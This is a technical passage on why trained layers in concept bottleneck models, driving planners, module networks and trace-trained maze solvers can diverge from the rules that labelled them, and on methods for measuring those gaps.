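Upstream layers also learn from labels, and mistakes in those labels can cause the layers to make mistakes when the system is used. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped concept labels in the bird training data and measured the resulting models. They also intervened by replacing every predicted concept with its correct value before the final layer used it.

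| Concept labels flipped in training | Concepts right | Species right | Species right after correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At the highest noise level, with 40% of the labels flipped, the model still got 85% of its concepts right but almost never identified the bird. Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts did. The susceptible concepts were right only 39.6% of the time, worse than chance, and the others were right 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer were all susceptible. The experimenters had spread the errors evenly over the labels, but training concentrated them in the concepts to which the final layer was most sensitive.

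The last column shows which part of the model causes the errors. With clean training labels, correcting the concepts removes nearly all the errors, so they came almost entirely from upstream. At 40% noise, the same correction gets only 53.1% of the species right. Since the corrected concepts contain no mistakes, the remaining errors must come from wrong weights in the final layer, which means the bad concept labels damaged both layers.

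How much noise hurts a model depends partly on how developers train it. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that still work well when the network's weights change slightly. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise but hardly helped at 40%. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports better results with a different training objective. Under similar random flipping, models trained with the standard objective lost a good deal of accuracy on most datasets, while those trained with the new one lost much less, and some were largely unaffected even at 40%.

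Both experiments used random flips, and the activity study gives reason to doubt that these resemble real mistakes. Machine-made labels offer a more realistic test. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares expert annotations with labels from vision-language models, which relate images to text. On pictures of birds, 97% of the concepts that one such model, Grounding DINO, reported were present, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, the figures were 18% and 64%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the model's training data, since colours and shapes should not be hard to name. Checking this labeller only on birds would not have revealed how poorly it labels the shapes.

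Upstream errors may not show up in the final answer either. One bottleneck model, trained with labels from another vision-language model, had to decide whether a picture of shapes contained a red pill. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on that question, close to the 0.99 of a model trained on expert labels. On concept accuracy, also out of 1, it scored only 0.31, while the model trained on expert labels scored 0.99. An explanation that listed its concepts would therefore have been mostly wrong.

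Upstream errors can also change after a system goes into use. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several ways this happens. Blur or image noise can alter the predicted concepts even though the scene is the same, and an upstream gap measured on clean images would then be out of date. Moving a water bird onto a land background changes which concepts are actually present, but a final layer that relied on the background can still fail. The new setting may also require concepts that are missing from the list. Adapting the concepts and the final layer to unlabelled data from the new setting raised accuracy by up to 28%.

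### An expert that sees more than its student

In most of these examples, a better upstream layer could have produced the ideal output because the necessary information was in the input. Labels from driving simulators often depend on information that isn't in the input, because they come from privileged experts such as PDM-lite. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an influential project called Learning by Cheating, which used such an expert to train a student model that receives only images.

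Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the expert's extra information matters by restricting what PDM-lite could react to. The restricted expert ignores pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. The student has no direct information about speed limits and sees signs only occasionally, so the expert also keeps to the usual speed of nearby traffic if that is below the limit.

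Other changes make the expert rely less on precise speeds. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it predicts no collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves extra room around oncoming vehicles when turning across their path.

They then trained the same student network on the same amount of data from each expert. On Longest6 v2, whose routes are about two kilometres long, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On the much shorter routes of Bench2Drive, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. Both experts scored 73 on the long routes and about 97 on the short ones. The student did better because the new demonstrations relied less on things it could not know. The experiment changed visibility and precision together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

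Better perception can close only part of the gap between the ideal upstream outputs that a label assumes and the outputs the system actually produces. More training might teach a detector to find a visible pedestrian that it now misses, but not one completely hidden behind a parked van.

A label program could read the restricted expert's view instead of the simulator's full state, and its reasons would then refer less often to things outside the picture. Nguyen and colleagues did not try this, since their student learns to drive and writes no commentary. Even then, the traffic-light check, as they describe it, tests only whether a light is in the camera's field of view, so a red light directly behind the blue van in the SimLingo example would apparently still pass.

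Even after further improvements to its sensors, network and route information, the student scored at best 62 on the long routes, against the expert's 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to imitation itself, because small mistakes accumulate and take the car off its route, and the student has never learned to return. Labels collected along the expert's drives have the same gap, because the expert was rarely, if ever, in the situations that the student's mistakes create.

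## Why a trained layer may not follow the rule that labelled it

Even if every upstream layer is perfect, a layer trained on rule-generated labels can produce the right outputs without following the rule. Ordinary training data does little to prevent this.

### A planner that ignores the decision

In Commit2Drive, a driving model by Zhang and colleagues, one layer passes a decision such as "stop" to a planner, which also receives the scene. A rule derives each decision label from the expert's next three seconds of motion, so the label and the trajectory agree by construction. But a proof in the paper's supplement shows that training on such data does not favor a planner that uses the decision.

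Let x be the scene, a(x) the expert's trajectory in that scene, and d(x) the decision that the rule reads from the trajectory. A planner P takes a scene and a decision and returns a trajectory. Training on the expert's driving minimises the average, over all scenes, of

ℓ(P(x, d(x)), a(x)),

where ℓ measures how far the planned trajectory is from the expert's. The proposition has two parts:

- For every planner P, there is a planner P′ that ignores the decision and has exactly the same average loss.
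- Two planners that agree whenever the decision is d(x) have the same loss, whatever they do with any other decision.

To prove the first part, let P′(x, d) = P(x, d(x)) for every d, where d(x) is the decision paired with scene x in the training data. P′ ignores the decision it receives and uses d(x) instead. Training never supplies any other decision for x, so P and P′ produce the same trajectories on the training data. The second part holds because the loss is computed only on these pairs of scene and decision.

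Two scenes are enough for an example. The expert stops at a red light and accelerates on an open road.

| Scene | Decision received | In the training data? | Planner that uses only the decision | Planner that uses only the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | stop | yes | stops | stops |
| Open road | accelerate | yes | accelerates | accelerates |
| Red light | accelerate | no | accelerates | stops |
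| Open road | stop | no | stops | accelerates |

Both planners fit the training data perfectly and differ only in the last two rows. More driving data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because each new scene would also have only one decision.

The proof shows only that a planner can ignore the decision. P′ exists as a mathematical function, but whether training finds it depends on the network and the optimiser. Copying a one-word instruction may well be easier than inferring it from camera images.

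The proof also assumes that the scene determines the decision. Suppose two frames look the same to the camera, but in one the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The decision then contains information that the scene lacks, and a planner that uses the decision will have a lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the planner on the expert's decisions alone. In 32.4% of frames, its trajectory followed every decision they forced on it, compared with 99.0% for versions also trained on alternative decisions. A planner that ignored the decisions would be very unlikely to reach 32.4%, so this one seems to have used them, but unreliably.

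### Modules that take over each other's work

The same argument applies to any later layer that receives both an intermediate output and the raw input used to compute it. Some neural module networks have this structure, and *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* measured how far the modules depart from their intended functions.

In the visual half of the study, a network classifies a sentence about two images as true or false. For "All the dogs are black", the program finds and counts the dogs, picks out and counts the black ones, and checks that the two counts are equal. The basic network gets this example right even though its "find" module misses one of the dogs. Training had merged finding and filtering into one module, which could not be detected from the answer alone.

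For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A module's box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and it overlapped enough with an annotated box. The F1 score combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of annotated boxes that the module found. It could reach at most 0.89 because the modules choose among boxes that a separate detector proposes. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, so mistakes in translating sentences into programs did not affect the score.

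The original counting module had access to the boxes' visual features, so it could find the relevant boxes itself and leave the earlier modules with little to learn. One of the three remedies tried was to replace it with a module of fewer than 300 parameters that received only the boxes' positions and the probabilities the earlier modules gave them.

The second remedy was to hide irrelevant words from each module. Language encoders mix information between neighbouring words, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include "red". The "find" module may then return only red cars, leaving none for "filter" to remove. The third remedy was to pretrain "find" and "filter" on another dataset that had labels for the boxes.

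| Version | Answers right | F1, all modules | F1, "find" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Restricted, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Restricted, modules trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Restricted, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The full set of remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47, about half the maximum. The overall score also mixes upstream errors with rule errors, since a filter that receives the wrong boxes will score badly even if it filters perfectly. "Find" comes first in the program, so its rise from 0.12 to 0.52 is clearer evidence of a change in the module itself. "Relocate" fell from 0.27 to 0.21. It often deals with small objects such as tongues and spots, which are hard to annotate.

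The other half of the study used questions about passages of text, with annotations for 215 of them. Extra training signals for the modules that find numbers and dates improved faithfulness from 11.2 to 6.5 (a cross-entropy, so lower is better), and performance on the questions rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Another module could extract an answer directly from the passage, bypassing all the others. Removing it from networks that had to learn their programs without examples improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but again lowered performance, from 63.5 to 60.8.

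Modules that did their assigned jobs coped better with unfamiliar problems on text, but not on images. For text, the researchers trained networks on questions about maxima and "greater than", then tested them on minima and "less than". The extra module training raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

### Concept scores with extra information in them

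The final layer of a concept bottleneck model never sees the image, but it can still take a shortcut by using extra information in the concept scores. These scores are often *soft*, such as a probability of 0.03 that a bird has black wings, instead of *hard* yes-or-no values. A soft score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, which is how concept leakage arises.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates with handwritten digits that soft concept scores can carry information the true concepts lack. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both was "no" for every remaining image, so a classifier that relied on the true concepts to tell odd digits from even ones would be right 50% of the time. A second network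 that received the first network's two soft scores was right 69% of the time.

The concept network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so the task could not have shaped its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that this distance varies with the digit's general shape. For example, a 9 might get a slightly higher score for "4" than a 0 does because it looks slightly more like a 4, although neither is a 4. The second network can use such differences.

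Leakage increases when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the model has concepts for only two of the numbers. The true concepts determine the answer when those two numbers have the same sign; otherwise it depends on the third. AUC is the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. A quarter of such pairs tie on the true concepts, so the best possible AUC from those concepts is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. A network trained on the true concepts reached exactly that. The bottleneck model, with its concept and answer layers trained together, reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

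Adding a spare, unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not stop the leakage. Neither did removing correlations between concepts, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

A label program that rounds each concept score to "yes" or "no" would miss this leakage. Every rounded concept may be correct, and the recomputed label will then match the ideal one, even though the final layer uses the decimals that rounding discards. Debole and colleagues note that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly harm performance.

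Extra information encoded in a concept score can do harm once people act on the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, which doctors read from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes evidence of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will change that encoded evidence too, and the recommendation may shift for reasons unrelated to grade.

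### How much leaks

Parisini and colleagues define two measures. *Interconcept leakage* is extra information in one concept's score about another concept. *Concepts-task leakage*, or CTL, is extra information about the answer. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use the second in this form, where y is the answer:

CTL for concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(c\*ᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before the concepts are known, and I(ĉᵢ; y) is how much of that uncertainty the predicted score removes. The measure subtracts the amount that the concept's true value would have removed. In the digit experiment, the true value of "is a 4" removes none, so all the information its score gives about whether the digit is odd or even counts as leakage.

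*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead uses I(y; ĉ | c\*), the information the scores add about the answer when *all* the true concepts are already known. The two measures can disagree. Parisini and colleagues trained models on two concepts and an answer that is "yes" if either concept is true. When concept training was weak, the score for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept. This counts as leakage under CTL, but the second measure is zero because the two true concepts already determine the answer. Anyone who assumed that the first score represented the first concept would still misread the model, so the second measure can miss a rule gap.

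Alshami and colleagues compared hard and soft models on three image datasets. The table gives the share of images each type classified correctly, with an ordinary network for comparison.

| Dataset | Hard concept models | Soft concept models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

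PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier trained on the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy, so about 60 points of the soft models' accuracy came from information other than the concepts' true values. Their concept accuracy was 98% or 99%, so an evaluator who checked only that would have found almost nothing wrong. On birds, where the concepts are more informative, soft scores gave no clear advantage. The difference on Pascal-Part is harder to interpret because hard models are also more difficult to train and the paper doesn't report the accuracy of a classifier trained on true concepts there.

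The hard models leaked almost nothing by the CTL measure, and the soft models leaked more. Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits how much the soft models leak. That fits poorly with the PartImageNet result, but CTL averages over single concepts, and 40 scores that each leak a little can together leak a lot.

A low score can also result from a shortcut. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL for four designs, with one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so it doesn't depend on leakage through them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such side routes as part of the concept representation, so the measurement includes whatever passes through them.

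The obvious fix is to round the scores before the final layer uses them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. On PartImageNet, which has too few concepts, rounding hurts performance. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, can together capture a good deal about an image.

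A gap between the rule and what a model does can also occur inside the concept layer. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute replaces another. The models recognised the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is below chance, although all but one had a concept accuracy of 95% or 96% on ordinary photographs. The models seem to have memorised which concepts go with which species. Labels set by majority vote within each species, like those of Koh and colleagues, make this easy, because a layer can get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting its list of concepts, without checking for each one, such as black wings, in the picture.

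### Models trained on a solver's search

Some models write out intermediate steps as text before they answer. If a solver wrote the steps in their training data, those steps are unusually detailed ideal labels, since they record exactly how the solver reached its answer. A trained model may reproduce these steps without reaching its own answer the way the solver did.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Their solver used A\*, a standard search algorithm that ranks each open cell by the number of steps taken to reach it plus an estimate of the steps remaining. A\* repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest total and opens its neighbours, until it closes the goal. The solver recorded each opening and closing in a search trace, with the cell's coordinates and both numbers. The researchers then trained networks of about 380 million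 parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and the resulting path.

A checker replays a network's trace while keeping its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejects the trace at the first illegal operation, such as opening a wall or closing a cell that was never open. A path counts as correct if it leads legally from start to goal, even if it is not the shortest.

For a second set of networks, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the correct path but another maze's search.

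| Type of maze | Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching corridors | paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Branching corridors | correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Branching corridors | swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Randomly placed walls | correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

The network trained on swapped traces writes out a search of a different maze, then usually gives a correct path through the one it was given, so the path can hardly come from that search. The traces still help in some way, because a network trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They infer that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

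The case is less clear for networks trained on correct traces. On familiar mazes with corridors, 97.7% of their correct paths followed a valid trace, so the label "found the path by A\* search" would at least match the written trace nearly every time. The match weakened on harder mazes. A network trained on 50,000 mazes, with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens (the units of text a model processes), solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces.

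Further training can also make correct answers more common while making valid traces less common among them. Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On mazes with randomly placed walls, the network's correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. A developer who had checked the traces only before this stage would have greatly overestimated their validity afterward. On mazes with corridors, validity stayed at about 97% to 98%.

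The results for a larger, pretrained model partly conflict with this. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on mazes with corridors and described the search in ordinary sentences. On three types of corridor maze, the version trained on correct traces solved 99.3% to 100%, with a valid trace every time. The version trained on swapped traces did worse on all five types of maze in the test. It solved 76.6% of the hardest corridor mazes, compared with 99.3% for the version trained on correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main findings. But a version trained on paths alone solved 78.2% of those hardest mazes, so only the correct traces helped there. Whether the content of a trace matters seems to depend on the model and the task.

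### Questions split into steps by rule

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) ran a similar test on questions about short texts. A rule splits each question into a classification step, which names the type of question, and a retrieval step, which finds the relevant facts. One question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while employed by Haigazian University in 1965–66. The correct trace classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during" and retrieves the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

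The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, on such traces. They also trained versions on traces that gave the wrong type and the wrong facts but always ended with the right answer. The Llama model trained on these incorrect traces classified the Hasratyan question as "overlap", retrieved a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, and correctly answered with the museum.

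Wrong steps also preceded right answers in models that had trained on correct traces. The table gives shares of all test questions.

| Question set | Right answer, wrong trace | Right answer, right trace |
|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping events) | 25.7% | not stated |
| MARCO (search-engine queries) | 32.7% | 2.5% |
| bAbI (simple reasoning puzzles) | 71.54% | 22.61% |

On these figures, about 93% of the right answers on MARCO and 76% on bAbI came after a wrong trace. An explanation that presented the trace as how the system reached the answer would usually have been wrong about at least one step.

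The scoring may exaggerate the problem. The bAbI questions typically need about three facts, and both models scored exactly 24.73% on retrieval, which suggests that strict matching may have rejected many partly correct traces. A model may also not need the classification step, since one can find the museum from the dates without deciding whether the relation is "during" or "overlap".

Training on wrong steps had no consistent effect on the answers. On CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B answered 63.88% of questions correctly when trained on wrong traces and 52.88% when trained on correct ones. On MARCO, it did better with correct traces, at 26.3% against 20.3%. A larger Llama model also did slightly better on CoTemp with correct traces, at 82.02% against 79.30%. Bhambri and colleagues tested whether right steps and right answers were associated in the small models trained on wrong traces, found no significant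 association, and concluded that the two were statistically independent. But failing to find an association doesn't prove there is none, and one would least expect to see it in models trained on deliberately wrong steps.

### Could the algorithm be there anyway?

A network that writes a faulty trace may still be running the algorithm internally and only making mistakes when it writes the search down. Such mistakes matter because the maze checker rejects a whole trace for one error anywhere in thousands of tokens. Across all five types of test maze, 57.4% of the traces from the network trained on corridor mazes were invalid. Roughly three in five of those failed because the checker could not parse some of the text, not because of an illegal search step.

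Some of the errors are harder to explain as slips. In 8.24% of responses, the trace obeyed every rule of A\* but the network gave a different path from the one the trace implied. Either it miscopied the path or it got the path from somewhere else. The decline on longer mazes is weaker evidence against the objection. A\* works the same way however long the search takes, but a network could run A\* and still lose track of the search in a long text.

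The swapped traces show that a network can solve mazes without writing out a relevant search, but they do not show how a different network, trained on correct traces, solves them. The proof about planners has the same limit. It shows that the training data permits another method, but not whether training produced that method. Valmeekam and colleagues argue only that intermediate text need not have a meaning that a reader can interpret, and they allow that it sometimes may.

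Even a valid trace doesn't show that the network used it to find the path, because the network could have found the path separately. Both studies compare finished traces with finished answers, which cannot distinguish these cases. An experimenter could test this by editing the trace halfway through so that the search leads down a different corridor. If the network still gives its original path, the path did not depend on the edited part of the trace.

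## How to measure the gap between labels and behaviour

Comparing ideal labels directly with behaviour measures the total gap but doesn't show which layer causes it. To find that out, an evaluator also needs the recomputed label for every case, which requires a record of the system's intermediate outputs.

### Three answers for every case

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the finished system on cases it did not train on. Log what every layer outputs, along with the true facts that the label program reads.
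2. Apply the label rule to the true facts to get the ideal label, r(c\*).
3. Apply the same rule to the logged outputs to get the recomputed label, r(ĉ).
4. Translate what the system did into the same categories to get the behaviour, b.
5. For every case, note which of the three agree.

Zhang and colleagues kept a log that could be used to measure this gap. Twice per simulated second, they stored each driving model's detections, stated decision and planned trajectory, the motion that followed, and the true state of all road users within 30 metres. They also replayed logged moments with and without the logging code and got identical plans and controls, so the logging had not altered the driving.

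Step 3 needs both sets of facts in the same form. A simulator stores "red", whereas a detector may output a box with a confidence score, so someone has to decide what score counts as a detection. Commit2Drive uses one function to turn both the simulator's annotations and its own detections into sentences, and ignores boxes that score 0.3 or less. The recomputed label should use the same cut-off as the running system, or the upstream gap will include differences that never reached the later layer.

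Step 4 also involves choices, such as how many seconds of each trajectory to read. When Zhang and colleagues used 2.5 seconds, the longest period that all their models planned for, Commit2Drive's plan contradicted its stated decision in 1.8% of frames. Over three seconds, the period for which the model defines its decisions, there were no contradictions. Such settings are best fixed before looking at the results.

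*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced an early measure similar to the upstream gap. A planner forecasts the car's position twice, first from the true objects in a scene and then from the objects that a detector found, and the score is the difference between the two forecasts. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) cautions that such scores depend on the planner, so only scores from the same planner are comparable. Upstream gaps likewise depend on the label rule and can be compared only when the rule is the same.

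### How the three gaps constrain each other

Let U be the upstream gap, R the rule gap and M the total gap. If the ideal label equals the recomputed label, and the recomputed label equals the behaviour, the ideal label equals the behaviour. Every case that counts towards M therefore also counts towards U or R, so M ≤ U + R.

The same argument works for the other two gaps, so U ≤ M + R and R ≤ M + U. Rearranging these gives M ≥ U − R and M ≥ R − U. Together,

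|U − R| ≤ M ≤ U + R.

Suppose the only labels are "yield" and "do not yield", and the log contains 1,000 cases. The ideal and recomputed labels differ in 120 cases, and the recomputed label and the behaviour differ in 150. The total gap is therefore between 30 and 270 cases. Say the evaluator counts 210.

With only two categories, these counts reveal how often both errors occurred together. If the recomputed label differs from the ideal label, and the behaviour differs from the recomputed label, the behaviour must be back at the ideal label. Call the number of such cases B. Then

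210 = (120 − B) + (150 − B), so B = 30.

| Ideal and recomputed label | Recomputed label and behaviour | Ideal label and behaviour | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | 760 |
| different | same | different | 90 |
| same | different | different | 120 |
| different | different | same | 30 |

The label matches the behaviour in 790 cases, but in 30 of them only because two errors cancelled. For example, the detector might miss a pedestrian while the decision layer breaks its rule and yields to a parked van, so the behaviour matches the label "yield" by accident.

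A perfect detector would remove the 90 disagreements caused by upstream errors alone. It would also turn the 30 accidental agreements into disagreements, assuming the decision layer kept departing from the rule in the same cases. Fixing all 120 upstream differences would therefore reduce the total number of disagreements by only 60, from 210 to 150.

With more than two categories, two errors don't always cancel out. For example, the ideal label might be "stop", the recomputed label "slow down" and the behaviour "accelerate". The evaluator then has to count the combinations from the log, because the three totals no longer determine how often each one occurs.

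### Agreement by chance

Whether a total gap of 21% is large depends on how often the label and the behaviour would agree by chance. Suppose each is "yield" in 30% of cases. If they were unrelated, both would be "yield" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both "do not yield" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. They would agree in 58% of cases and differ in 42%, so the observed gap is half of what chance would produce.

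Cohen's kappa expresses this as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.79 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues report 1 − κ, which they call the normalised gap. It equals the observed gap divided by the gap expected by chance, here 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. A value of 0 means perfect agreement, 1 means the agreement expected by chance, and anything above 1 means less agreement than that. They normalise the gap to avoid rewarding a model that always announces it will keep its speed and usually does. Such a model's raw gap would be small even if its announcements had no connection to its driving.

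Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. The dataset paper *BanTMedQA* (2026) describes two raters who each approved 95.0% of the items they checked. They agreed on 90.4% of items, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa was −0.011. A test drive in which the car rarely has to yield could give a similar result.

Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient, was 0.894 on the same ratings. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that every such coefficient assumes a particular model of chance, and that switching to AC1 changes what is estimated. I would publish the full table of labels against behaviour next to the raw and normalised gaps. In the running example, the table would show that the system yielded in 195 of the 300 cases labelled "yield", compared with 90 expected by chance.

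### Scoring the reasons

When a label gives a reason for a decision, the reason needs its own score. The simplest check is whether the fact cited in the ideal label appears in the logged upstream outputs. In the missed-light example, the decision would match the label, but the reason would fail this check because the light is absent from those outputs.

Suppose 200 labels say that the car stops because the light is red, but the detector reported a red light in only 180 of those cases. At least 20 labels then give the wrong reason for the system's behaviour. The number may be higher, because the decision layer could have ignored a red light that the detector reported.

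In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set out a longer series of checks for driving models that write text before they plan. They check whether the scene description fits the camera image, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They prove that if the judge made no mistakes, a model whose actions depend on the scene only through this text would pass every check. However, a model can also pass every check while computing its trajectory without using the text.

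Facts that depend on a numerical threshold need some tolerance. Zhang and colleagues count a road user as a hazard if the car would reach it within three seconds. A detector that estimates 3.1 seconds instead of 2.9 has made a trivial error, but a strict comparison would record a missed hazard. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not score frames close to the threshold.

### Separating cases by upstream errors

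An average over all cases can hide how the later layer reacts to bad input. In the 1,000 cases, the decision layer departed from the rule in 13.6% of those where the ideal and recomputed labels agreed (120 of 880) and 25% of those where they differed (30 of 120).

If the two kinds of error were independent, they would coincide in about 18 cases instead of 30. Perhaps the decision layer also receives the camera image and yields to some pedestrians that the detector missed. In that case, some of the 30 agreements would not be accidents, but the recomputed label would still misdescribe how the system reached its decision.

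A useful analysis splits the cases into three groups: every upstream output the rule uses was right, an upstream error left the label unchanged, or an upstream error changed the label. If the labels contain only decisions, the missed light belongs to the second group, which looks like perfect agreement in a comparison of labels.

Other splits can show where a rule stops describing the system. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) divides inputs into regions where a proposed interpretation of a network holds and regions where it fails, then looks for what distinguishes them, which can reveal a variable the interpretation left out. Zhang and colleagues divided driving frames by type of scene, using the simulator's true state and the planned scenario but no model outputs. Every model was therefore evaluated on the same groups, and failing to detect a pedestrian could not move a frame into an easier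 group.

### What interventions can establish

Agreement alone doesn't show that a later layer uses the intermediate output, as we saw with the planner that ignores its decision. Changing that output while keeping the scene fixed can test whether the layer uses it.

One option is to give the later layer the ideal outputs, as Park and colleagues did with their bird classifiers, so that only its own errors remain. In the running example, this would test the prediction that a perfect detector leaves 150 disagreements.

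*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the same correction one group of concepts at a time and plots how accuracy changes. In its tests, models with hard (yes-or-no) concepts improved slowly with the first few corrections but reached high accuracy once most concepts were right. An evaluator who had corrected only a few concepts would have concluded that these models made little use of their concepts.

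*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also inserts incorrect concept values. A model that gets its information by another route should gain little from correct values and lose little from incorrect ones. The paper treats the result as a measure of responsiveness rather than direct evidence of leakage, because other differences between models can also affect how strongly they respond.

Where the experimenter makes a change determines which parts of the system it tests. *Measuring What Matters* gives the example of a detector that reports dots on unmarked skin. A user can correct that report before the final layer receives it, which tests the final layer alone. Editing the picture to add or remove dots tests the detector and the final layer together.

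**Forcing a value.** The experimenter can also set an intermediate output to each possible value in turn and count how often the behaviour follows. Zhang and colleagues define the *follow rate* for a forced decision k as the share of frames in which the new trajectory counts as k.

A planner that ignores the decision still has a follow rate above zero. Suppose there are four possible decisions and the experimenter forces each of them on every frame. The trajectory is the same under all four, so it always matches exactly one of them, and the average follow rate is 25%. Scores only slightly above 25% are weak evidence that the planner uses its decision. A stricter measure counts the frames in which the planner follows all four decisions when each is forced, and this planner would score zero.

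If the intermediate output is text, the wording itself can affect the result. Manalu and colleagues therefore compare each change of meaning with a paraphrase of the original text:

effect = change in trajectory after altering the meaning − change in trajectory after paraphrasing.

If reversing the decision in the model's text moves the planned path by 0.5 metres on average and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.4, only 0.1 metres counts as an effect of the meaning. The model's own unedited text is also fed back through the same procedure to check that the insertion works. The size of an effect is judged against how far the path moves when the cameras are blanked out.

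In a separate test, researchers remove an object from the camera images and let the model write a new reason and plan a new trajectory. This shows whether each output responds to the scene, but not whether the trajectory depends on the reason, because the image may influence both directly.

Forcing an upstream output to a chosen value comes closest to testing the claim in an ideal label. Foutter and colleagues call a model *mechanistically faithful* if its action depends on the scene only through its written steps. In such a model, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, because the image has no other route by which to restore the original path. One successful test does not prove that the model is faithful in every scene, but a failure is evidence that such a route exists or that the planner does not respond to its instructions.

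### Swapping internal states between inputs

Many networks have no labelled variable for "red light". The information may be spread over hundreds of internal values, so an experimenter cannot change it by editing a single value. Research on *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a simple model describes the workings of a complicated one, addresses this with *interchange interventions*.

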